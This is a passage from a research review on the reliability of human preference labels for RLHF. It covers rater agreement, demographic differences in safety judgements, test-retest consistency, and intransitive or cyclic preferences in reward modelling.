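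The raters agreed moderately well about how wordy a response was, yet length was the most common cause of diverging preferences. People can agree that an answer is long but disagree about whether that is good. Ratings on a descriptive criterion such as verbosity can therefore be fairly reliable even if the preferences that depend on it are not.

Newer evidence suggests that agreement depends more on how narrowly a question is framed than on its subject. *LoCar* (2026), a study of in-car voice assistants, reports substantial to near-perfect agreement on the use of honorifics and the handling of harmful questions. Honorifics are a social convention, but a rater with a clear rule can check them. Agreement was lower on clarification and conciseness, where raters may differ on how much information is too much. Careful questions don't guarantee agreement, though. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*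 (2026), four people rated each AI-generated dialogue in a sample on qualities that included correctness and coverage, and alpha was near zero and sometimes negative.

Rater agreement on harm can therefore vary widely. Judgements of harm were among the most consistent in *LoCar*, but in *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers agreed on safety slightly less often than on helpfulness. Some of the clearest evidence that labels depend on who the rater is also comes from judgements of harm.

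### Differences between groups: safety

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected safety labels from a deliberately diverse group of raters. In the more balanced part of the dataset, 104 people in the United States each judged all 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. For each conversation, they answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and other problems. A single "yes" made that rater's overall label for the conversation "unsafe".

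*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which the user talks of going to look for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe, and 8 were unsure.

| Raters | Share who called it unsafe |
|---|---|
| White (25 people) | 36% |
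| Black (23 people) | 70% |
| Men | 55% |
| Women | 61% |
| Gen Z | 55% |
| Gen X or older | 67% |

Homan and colleagues suggest that Black raters' sensitivity reflects generations of racist violence. The 34-point gap is large, but the groups are small, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from under 10 points to about 60. The researchers also picked this conversation to illustrate disagreement, so it isn't typical.

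Even here, if "unsure" counts as not unsafe, race accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the two groups' labels. The rest is disagreement among raters of the same race. Two Black raters drawn at random would agree about 58% of the time (0.70² + 0.30²), two White raters about 54%, and one of each 44%.

Homan and colleagues analysed ratings of 1,340 conversations by 252 raters, using a statistical model that allows for some raters being stricter and some conversations being worse. The effect of gender depended on ethnicity, so simple comparisons between men and women, or between ethnic groups, missed part of the pattern. The combined effects were particularly strong among South Asian and East Asian women. Indigenous and South Asian raters responded more strongly than others to the severity of harm, but only ten raters identified as Indigenous, so the result for that group could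 easily reflect a few individuals.

Expertise mattered too. Aroyo and colleagues found that the crowd's majority label differed from a trust-and-safety expert's label on 34% of conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Since the experts also write rater guidelines, they may have applied a stricter standard, or they may have noticed problems that the crowd missed. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from rater error and poor task design.

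### Differences between groups: country and politics

PRISM covers a wider range of people and topics. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and to rate the replies on a hidden scale from 1 to 100. Participants received no definition of a good response. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, rating their importance at 86 to 89 on average. Their ratings of how important it was for a model to reflect their own values averaged 54 and varied widely.

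In 40 cases, different people happened to rate the same reply to the same prompt, and their highest and lowest ratings were 35.4 points apart on average. When one person rated two identical replies, the average gap was only 5.8 points, so random error in placing the slider explains little of the disagreement. The 5.8-point gap probably understates how much raters would change their minds over time, because they usually saw the identical replies together.

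Differences in values account for only part of the 35.4 points. Three people rated the same reply to "Hello" at 1, 24 and 100, and much of that gap may come from some raters scoring more harshly than others.

The effect of geography is less clear. In a ranking of 21 models, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, Llama 7B seven places lower among those in Asia, and PaLM 2 four places lower among those in the US. These shifts are large, but Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people drawn at random from the whole sample were also very unstable, so part of any regional shift may be due to chance.

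People from different backgrounds also asked about different things. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the estimated effects of identity on topic were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. For example, participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. A model that handles abortion badly could therefore get lower ratings from Americans even if everyone judged its answers the same way.

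PRISM is also a limited sample of the world's population. All its participants spoke English, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they were disproportionately White, Western and educated. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a newer dataset on values in different countries, makes a similar criticism.

For the survey behind the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* used nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. Most of the response sets varied along one of two dimensions that account for much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey: religious and traditional versus secular values, and economic and physical security versus self-expression.

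The two dimensions did not explain differences between the five countries. The countries' distributions were similar, with most people near the middle and a substantial number in every combination of values. The researchers suggest this is because requests for travel tips or writing help are not political. The result is a reason not to assume that one rater from each country makes a dataset representative, or that national survey averages predict what people want from a chatbot.

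But the spread within each country may overstate how much people's values differ. Each participant's score on a dimension was the average of only about seven choices, or fewer if they picked the default response. If people chose at random among a traditional, a balanced and a secular response, most would score near the middle of the 0 to 1 scale, but some would land well to either side by luck. The standard deviation of their scores would be about 0.15.

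There is less evidence on politics. PRISM's demographic questions covered religion and ethnicity but not political views, and DICES controlled for ethnicity, gender and age. The two dimensions in the five-country survey correlate with common political divides, but this is not a direct comparison of labels from left-wing and right-wing raters. Homan and colleagues describe an earlier study by Sap and others in which raters' backgrounds and beliefs correlated with whether they flagged anti-Black social media posts as offensive, but less so with their judgements of vulgar posts or posts in African-American English.

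### Disagreement that the responses can hide

Raters can only disagree about differences between the responses they are shown. In the research behind the five-country survey, four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over 21 models. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. Two people with opposite views on religion may agree on which of two secular answers is better, and a developer could mistake that agreement for shared values.

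Movva and colleagues found that responses varied in different ways in PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that gave people the same instruction for conversations about their values. PRISM took its responses from many models, and they differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the subject at all. Community Alignment asked one model for diverse answers, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned environmental issues.

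Community Alignment also provides some of the best evidence that raters have consistent individual tastes. Its median participant took part in 26 conversations, enough to look for patterns in one person's choices. Movva and colleagues used a few examples from each person to estimate which subjective features that person liked, and this improved their predictions of the person's other choices. Random mistakes on one prompt would not help predict choices on another, so at least part of the disagreement comes from preferences that persist across conversations.

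## Whether the same rater gives the same answer twice

The Community Alignment results suggest that people's tastes carry over from one conversation to the next, but a rater might still label a particular pair differently the second time. Most preference datasets can't be used to check this, because each rater sees a pair only once. When two raters give opposite labels, they may want different things, or each may have chosen almost at random.

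### Ways to test one rater

Researchers test a rater's consistency by repeating a question under conditions that shouldn't change the answer. *Position*, a 2026 paper for ICML by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, describes four such checks.

| Check | What the rater sees | What an inconsistent answer may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest | The same item at a later time | No real opinion, carelessness or a change of mind |
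| Framing | The same content in different words | A judgement that depends on wording |
| Order | The same responses in a different order | A habit of favouring one position |
| Cross-item | Different items that involve the same value | No settled position on that value |

A rater who answers differently when a question is reworded might also have answered differently with the same wording, so a framing check needs a test-retest result for comparison to help tell whether the wording caused the change.

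A test-retest check needs a gap long enough that raters don't just remember their first answer. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves. Of those that gave enough detail, most repeated the items within the same session. Two earlier studies compared different gaps and found that consistency fell as the gap grew. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks in their own experiment.

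*Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking a rater's consistency without having them label anything twice, by looking for cycles among the pairwise choices they have already made. But a rater can also produce a cycle by switching criteria, for example from grammar to fluency.

### What repeated labels show

There is very little direct evidence on whether raters repeat their choices between model responses. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged a total of 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 (68%).

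Participants repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". A difference in this direction is expected, but with so few comparisons it could easily be chance. The overall rate was 68%, and could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 78%. Not all of the remaining 32% were reversals, because participants also counted as inconsistent if they picked a winner the first time and called the responses about the same the second time.

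If they had all been reversals, the earlier formula linking agreement to accuracy would imply that participants' choices matched their own usual preferences 80% of the time. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted each participant's usual preference would then match only 80% of their labels. The participants were judging answers to their own questions, so they can't have been guessing what another user wanted.

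Studies of other kinds of label have found similar rates. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), German speakers who were fluent in English labelled texts as hateful or not, then did so again two to eight weeks later. The 22 who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. Half of the texts reappeared in the other language, but this did not make the labels less stable.

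In *Consistency is Key*, 16 people relabelled 50 items for each of four tasks and gave the same answer 74.2% of the time. They were no more consistent in judging whether one sentence follows from another, a supposedly objective question, than in judging whether a text was offensive. The researchers chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so the rate for ordinary items is probably higher.

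These results affect how one should interpret disagreement between raters. Suppose that rater a has a probability q_a of calling a particular text hateful, and that the two sittings are independent. Averaged over raters and texts,

disagreement between two raters = one rater's disagreement with themselves + average of (q_a − q_b)²

The final term measures lasting differences between people. In the hate-speech experiment, two different people disagreed on 35.8% of texts, and the same person changed their answer between sittings on 25.5%. Lasting differences account for only about 10 of the 36 percentage points of disagreement, and the rest is variation within each person. Majority votes were steadier than individual answers, with 88.4% unchanged at the second sitting, because some of that variation cancels out.

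Nobody has published the same comparison for preference pairs on a useful scale. Movva and colleagues found that raters have persistent tastes, so differences in their underlying tendencies do account for some of the disagreement in preference data. But if the proportions are anything like those for hate speech, much of the disagreement would remain even if all raters had the same tendencies.

### Answers without opinions and preferences made on the spot

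In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Many preference tasks don't offer a "don't know" option, though adding one to a survey can change the results dramatically.

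The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1995 that people often construct a preference while they are answering instead of recalling one they already had. Their answer then depends on which considerations the question brings to mind. For example, people choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate. They may also choose one option but give the other a higher score, which might explain some of the mismatch that Dsouza and Kovatchev found between students' scores and their paired choices.

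A reward model can learn nothing from a non-attitude, but it may learn something from a constructed preference. A rater who picks response A on 75% of occasions has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley-Terry model can represent as a score difference of about 1.1. However, some of the variation may come from wording or position, and the developer doesn't want the model to learn those effects.

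Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice is swapped. Fifty participants each compared 20 pairs of responses. On four of those pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, this participant described the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

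This looks like preference construction, but Wu didn't ask anyone to make the same choice again. Participants saw only one response on the second page and may have forgotten which text they had picked. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps. The experiment does weaken the common safeguard of having raters explain their choices in writing, because a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the rater had a settled preference.

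### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for inconsistency in PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, and in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They used software that measures how similar two texts are in meaning to find pairs of similar items rated by the same person. A pair counted as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points.

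| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs that differed by at least 15 points | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |

Many of these raters had not contradicted themselves, because the items they rated were similar but not identical. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had the same prompt, but only 65 had the same reply. In the other 71, the rater may have noticed a real difference between the replies.

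The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues considered only three of those pairs equivalent. In the other four, they expected people to rate one prompt as more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons, the rater gave the higher harm rating to the prompt the researchers expected.

The paper also gives a much higher figure for PRISM, where the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure seems to come from a larger pool of about 44,000 pairs, which probably includes different models' replies to the same prompt. People have good reason to rate those replies differently.

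#### The 44 identical cases

Among the inconsistent PRISM pairs, 44 had exactly the same prompt, reply and model. In one example, one person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases by probable cause.

| Cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% |
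| Measurement artifact, such as a misread reply | 4 | 9% |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% |

One person rated the same neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, an example of a constructed preference. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind at the time.

The 57% figure covers only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so it is not the share of non-attitudes among all labels, or even among all repeated labels. The researchers also classified the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is not surprising that they classed all 18 greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They classed none of the four cases about contested values that way, although the paper considers the problem most serious for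 value judgements.

Large swings also seem unusual, since Kirk and colleagues found an average gap of 5.8 points between the same person's ratings of identical replies. People usually saw identical replies together, so some of the 44 cases may be two copies of a reply on one screen rather than ratings from separate occasions. One reply, rated 100 and 50, mentions tips on investing the user's money and is unlikely to have appeared word for word in two separate conversations.

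#### Changes of wording

For the three pairs of equivalent prompts in PluriHarms, the same rater's two harm ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

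On average, people rated the first reactor prompt at 79.6 and the second at 64.7. The wording may have swayed many of them in the same direction, or they may have thought ignoring alarms sounded more like sabotage than maximising power did. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and others could reasonably disagree.

In PluriHarms, two prompts about security research had almost equal average ratings, but 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute such differences to wording. However, nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much people's ratings would have changed even if the wording had stayed the same.

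#### Majority labels that flip

According to the paper, removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency here refers instead to how much a rater's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, compared with a random selection of that rater's ratings. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, so removing the others makes the combined labels stricter.

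This measure may penalise good judgement. A rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 will look more consistent than one who gives a low rating to a question about how schools keep records and a high rating to a request for a pupil's personal details.

The appendix describes a simulation with panels of five raters. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The paper does not report how many labels would change with a random half, but some would, because almost any change of panel can flip the label on a borderline prompt.

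#### From ratings to preference pairs

PRISM and PluriHarms contain ratings, whereas RLHF and DPO usually train on choices between two responses. A rater who becomes harsher may lower both ratings without changing which response they prefer. But if two responses are almost equally good, a two-point change in one rating can reverse the choice. The rates for the two datasets therefore can't be converted into a share of preference pairs that would flip.

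Ghafouri and colleagues also did not retrain a reward model. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, would improve one.

### Inattention and better noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone, though a simpler explanation for much of this inconsistency, wouldn't explain why it persists among people who pass attention checks or why it varies with content and wording. The hate-speech experiment supports the first point, because people who passed every check still changed a quarter of their labels. Including the six who had failed a check made little difference.

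Attention checks consist of a few obvious items, so passing them doesn't show that a rater read everything else carefully. One rater who passed them all repeated only 20% of their own labels. Random choices would be expected to repeat 50%, so this rater may have mixed up the two options.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of raters' inconsistency, so developers can't easily screen for it in advance.

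Another objection is that statisticians can already handle noisy labels by extending the Bradley-Terry model so that each rater and each item has its own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models could capture much of the inconsistency, but argue that the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a developer should discard a non-attitude but reword a question that people misunderstand. They add that inconsistent raters lean towards calling content harmless, which ordinary noise models don't predict, although that evidence depends on their questionable measure of variation within themes.

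Whichever view is right, having raters label some pairs more than once would help. With only one label from each rater on each pair, even a sophisticated noise model has little basis for telling a rater who wavers from one who firmly disagrees with the others.

### A rater who is consistently wrong

A rater can pass every consistency check and still give invalid labels. Suppose a developer wants "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive, but one rater always takes it to mean informative. That rater will probably choose the same response next week, when the wording changes, and when the order of the responses is reversed. The labels reflect a real and stable preference, but for the wrong quality. The three raters in the earlier medical example, who always chose the longer answer, would also pass these checks.

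Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend other ways to find such misreadings, including interviewing raters about how they reach their judgements and testing for differential item functioning. This statistical test checks whether groups who otherwise answer alike respond differently to a particular item. It can detect when one group reads a criterion differently, but not when everyone misreads it in the same way.

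### Rater-state shift

Individual raters change their answers for their own reasons, but working conditions could also move many raters' answers in the same direction, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They use "rater-state shift" to mean a sustained change in a rater's emotions, attention or self-control during labelling. For example, raters who spend weeks reading about abuse and self-harm might come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

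This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that it has happened to preference raters. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers may have employers and conditions similar to those of preference raters.

In their calculation, if a fraction f of labels come from affected raters, and the shift raises those raters' probability of choosing a validating reply by δ, the average probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47, which adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward scores. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove this shift.

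Shared conditions would also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. The figures for f, δ and the correlation are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for preference labelling.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that raters' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content, but testing it requires records that only companies and their vendors hold. The other four concern the trained models:

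- Validation should be strongest in replies to prompts about trauma or loneliness, and weakest in replies to neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions should differ most on distressing prompts.
- Affected models should validate users' feelings more often relative to suggesting help or coping strategies.
- They should give fewer formulaic refusals to ambiguous prompts about safety, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts.

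The proposed audit would give each model 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral subjects and ambiguous safety cases, and measure the style of at least five replies to each prompt. A pilot comparing three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model, would test whether the measurements are reliable, but it could not establish what caused any difference. The comparisons that GPT-4o labelled for Tulu's DPO stage could at most pass on a style GPT-4o already had.

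A more direct test would be to have raters judge the same preference pairs before and after a period of distressing work. Random inconsistency should move choices towards and away from validating replies about equally, while a change caused by distress should move more of them towards validating replies. The first sitting would need to come before the distress begins, because raters who were already distressed might give the same answers both times and appear perfectly consistent.

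## Whether preferences form a consistent ranking

A rater who gives the same labels every time may still make choices that no ranking can reproduce. Someone who always prefers response A to B, B to C and C to A would pass any test-retest check, but no reward model could assign scores that match all three choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, such cycles arise only by chance.

### Transitivity of choices and of probabilities

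A rater's choices are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If there are no ties, transitive choices put all the responses in one order from best to worst.

Raters sometimes change their answers, so psychologists also define transitivity for probabilities. Let P(A over B) be the probability that a given rater, or one drawn at random from a group, chooses A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 0.5, then P(A over C) is too. In that case, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as high as the larger of the other two probabilities.

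The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still. It makes the log-odds of a choice, log[P / (1 − P)], equal to the difference between two scores, and those differences add up:

r_A − r_C = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C)

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score r, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C 84.5% of the time. A cycle in which each response beats the next more than half the time is impossible, because it would require r_A > r_B > r_C > r_A.

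Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, favour a different condition. It applies to people who have a transitive ranking at every moment, but not always the same one. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so A must beat C at least as often as the first two preferences occur together. This gives the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

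The table shows what each condition requires of the third probability.

| Condition | P(A over C) if the other two are 0.7 | P(A over C) if the other two are 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 0.5 | at least 0.5 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 0.7 | at least 0.9 |
| Bradley-Terry model | 0.845 | 0.988 |
| Triangle inequality | at least 0.4 | at least 0.8 |

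If raters prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.7 each, the triangle inequality still allows them to prefer C to A more often than not, a cycle that weak stochastic transitivity forbids. If both probabilities are 0.9, the triangle inequality is the stricter condition. Researchers who test different conditions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same choices are consistent.

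Single labels can still form an occasional cycle when these conditions hold. Even if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right and the preference probabilities for the three pairs are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, one label per pair will produce a cycle about 15% of the time. If the three responses have equal scores, a cycle occurs 25% of the time.

### Counting cycles

The statistician Maurice Kendall's coefficient of consistence measures how close a set of choices comes to a single ranking. It requires a complete set of comparisons, in which the rater judges every item against every other. The researcher counts the circular triads, meaning groups of three items whose choices form a cycle, and divides by the largest number possible. For an even number of items n,

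coefficient = 1 − (circular triads) / [(n³ − 4n) / 24]

A value of 1 means that the choices fit one ranking perfectly, and 0 means that they contain as many cycles as possible.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) calculates Kendall's coefficient of consistence for 80 answers to an open-ended survey question on economic policy. With 80 items, there can be at most (512,000 − 320) / 24 = 21,320 circular triads, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The paper found 639, so the coefficient is 1 − 639/21,320 = 0.97. Of all 82,160 triads, 0.8% were circular, compared with the 25% expected if coin tosses decided every comparison.

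JEV 1.13, a commercial AI system from TypeSafe, made these choices. JEV picks from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each, but does not write text. The coefficient therefore does not measure anything about human raters. It also does not measure whether JEV's choices were right, since a rule that always picked the longer answer would score 1 if no two answers had the same length.

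JEV's preferences were more consistent in direction than in strength. Its probabilities satisfied weak stochastic transitivity in 98.4% of the triples tested, but strong stochastic transitivity in only 80.2%. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong form, so it can't fit all of these probabilities exactly. However, some violations may be tiny, and JEV rounds its probabilities to two decimal places.

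The number of cycles is also a poor measure of the number of errors. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example with 102 items in which a single reversed choice creates either one cycle or 100, depending on how far apart the two items are in the ranking. In a ranking of 80 answers, reversing the choice between the best and the worst creates 78 cycles, while reversing the choice between two neighbours creates none, because the result is still a consistent ranking.

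### Three causes of cycles

#### Errors and near-ties

Cycles can come from a rater who has a consistent ranking but makes mistakes. If each choice is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that a triad is circular is

(1 − e)² × e + e² × (1 − e) = e(1 − e)

A rater like this would reverse a fraction 2e(1 − e) of their choices if they made the same comparisons again. If error is the only cause of circular triads, their share should therefore be about half this reversal rate.

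Cycles should be less common if errors fall mainly on near-ties, as they usually do, because most such errors only reverse neighbours in the ranking. When Denney and DiGiuseppe swapped the order of two answers, JEV picked a different winner in 37% of the pairs where it was least certain. Its pick never changed in the 12,103 pairs where it gave its choice a probability above 0.95.

#### Weighing attributes differently

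A rater can also produce a cycle without making any mistake. Suppose a rater prefers the warmer of two replies unless the other is clearly more accurate. Reply A is the warmest and least accurate, C is the coldest and most accurate, and B is in between on both. The rater picks A over B and B over C, because the differences in accuracy are too small to matter. But C is clearly more accurate than A, so the rater picks C over A.

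The psychologist Amos Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) also discusses his more general model, in which people add up the advantages and disadvantages of one option over another. This model can also produce cycles, for example if doubling a gap in accuracy more than doubles its weight, while gaps in warmth count in proportion to their size.

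#### Pooling consistent raters

The third cause can arise even when every rater is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, described it in 1785. Suppose three raters each have a clear ranking of three responses.

| Rater | Ranking | A or B? | B or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Second | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Third | C, A, B | A | C | C |
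| Majority | No consistent ranking | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank responses A, B and C, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. The majority then prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Any two raters agree on only one of the three pairs, which gives a kappa of −0.33, below the 0 expected if they chose at random.

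Across the nine labels, each of the three responses wins three times and loses three times, so the Bradley-Terry model gives them all the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. Ranking the responses in any order would match at most five of the nine labels, whereas a model that could predict each pair separately could match six.

One person's choices can also form a cycle over time. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an academic who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of three places is closest to her classroom that day. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, but it changes because she teaches in a different building each day. Over the week, she chooses the first place over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each two-thirds of the time. A rater who switches criteria between sessions could produce the same kind of cycle.

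Repeated comparisons help to tell these causes apart. Cycles caused by error appear inconsistently, while a rule like the one about warmth and accuracy produces the same cycle in the same direction each time. Cycles caused by pooling disappear when researchers analyse each rater or occasion separately.

### The dispute over individuals

Psychologists have studied cycles in individuals' preferences mainly with gambles. In 1969 Tversky published an experiment with five gambles, in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly smaller chance of winning. He selected eight people who seemed prone to cycles from 18 volunteers, and each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times. Several violated weak stochastic transitivity, and Tversky concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences.

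Regenwetter and colleagues raise two objections. First, a person who switches between transitive rankings can violate weak stochastic transitivity, as the academic does. Second, when choices are close to even, chance alone can produce a majority cycle, and a 1985 reanalysis by Iverson and Falmagne found that only one of Tversky's violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the same data against the triangle inequality and found that six of the eight participants violated it to some extent, but only one did so significantly.

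They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using three sets of gambles. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, only two, both from the same student, significantly violated the triangle inequality. In simulations, the test detected about 77% of violations, so it should have found more if they had been common.

A person can satisfy the triangle inequality without having a stable ranking. One student's choices satisfied it perfectly even though 49 of 200 triads were circular, almost exactly the rate expected from coin tosses. That student may have had no clear preference among the gambles.

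Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but argues that the triangle inequality test can miss them. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 rounds out of 100, and has the opposite preferences in the other 34. Their preferences form a cycle in every round, but the overall probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and A to C are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34. These satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost the same as the probabilities from an equal mix of three transitive rankings.

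Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at the whole pattern of choices in each round, and presenting each choice twice per round to estimate the error rate. In 2007, he and Gutierrez published a study that used this method with 327 people and gambles similar to Tversky's. For one set of three gambles, they estimated that about 1% of participants had truly intransitive preferences.

Birnbaum also questions the assumption that a person's repeated choices are independent. Of the 18 students, 15 gave less similar answers the further apart the rounds were, which suggests their preferences drifted. One student repeated the same cycle among four gambles in 12 of 20 rounds. Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's participants did have cyclic preferences, though he considers this less important than others have claimed.

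Ranyard and colleagues are more favourable to Tversky. They fitted a version of his model to individual choices from seven studies, including Tversky's and the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. The model fitted most people's choices well and predicted violations of weak stochastic transitivity for many of them. However, they kept the criterion that Regenwetter and colleagues reject, so the two groups partly disagree about what counts as an intransitive preference. A good fit also doesn't rule out a mixture of rankings, which can produce the same choice proportions.

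On balance, stable cycles within one person seem uncommon, even with gambles designed to produce them. It's less clear whether this holds for model responses. The gambles differed only in prize and probability, while two responses can differ in many ways, such as accuracy, tone and length, so raters have more opportunity to weigh different attributes in different comparisons.

### Cycles in groups

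Preference datasets usually combine labels from many people, so the combined preferences could contain cycles even if every rater is consistent. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, scores can match the majority's preference on every pair if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Matching only requires the response the majority prefers to have the higher score, so replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with another way of converting scores into probabilities would not avoid the problem.

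If responses can be scored so that the majority always prefers the one with the higher score, the majority's preferences can't form a cycle, because numbers can't. Conversely, if there is no cycle, the preferences already form a ranking, and each response can be scored by its place in it. Checking groups of three is enough to detect any cycle. For example, if the majority prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, then A, B and C form a cycle if it prefers C to A, and A, C and D form one if it prefers A to C.

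Estimates of how often such cycles occur depend on assumptions about the population. Three responses can be ranked in six ways. Liu and colleagues drew the shares of people holding each ranking at random and found that about 6% of the combinations produced a cycle. Because this treats every combination as equally likely, it is not an estimate for any real group of raters.

For larger numbers of responses, they prove that a cycle somewhere among them becomes almost certain. With n responses,

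P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result assumes at least three raters, each with a strict and transitive ranking that they draw at random, independently of the others. In the simplest version, all rankings are equally likely, so no response is better than any other. A second version gives each response a positive weight λ, and those with larger weights tend to rank higher. But the weights must stay within fixed limits however many responses there are. The constants then depend on these limits and on the number of raters.

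Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot accurately capture human preferences, and argue for training methods that can represent cycles. Their second version doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Under its assumptions, the probability that a random rater ranks response i above response j is

λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j)

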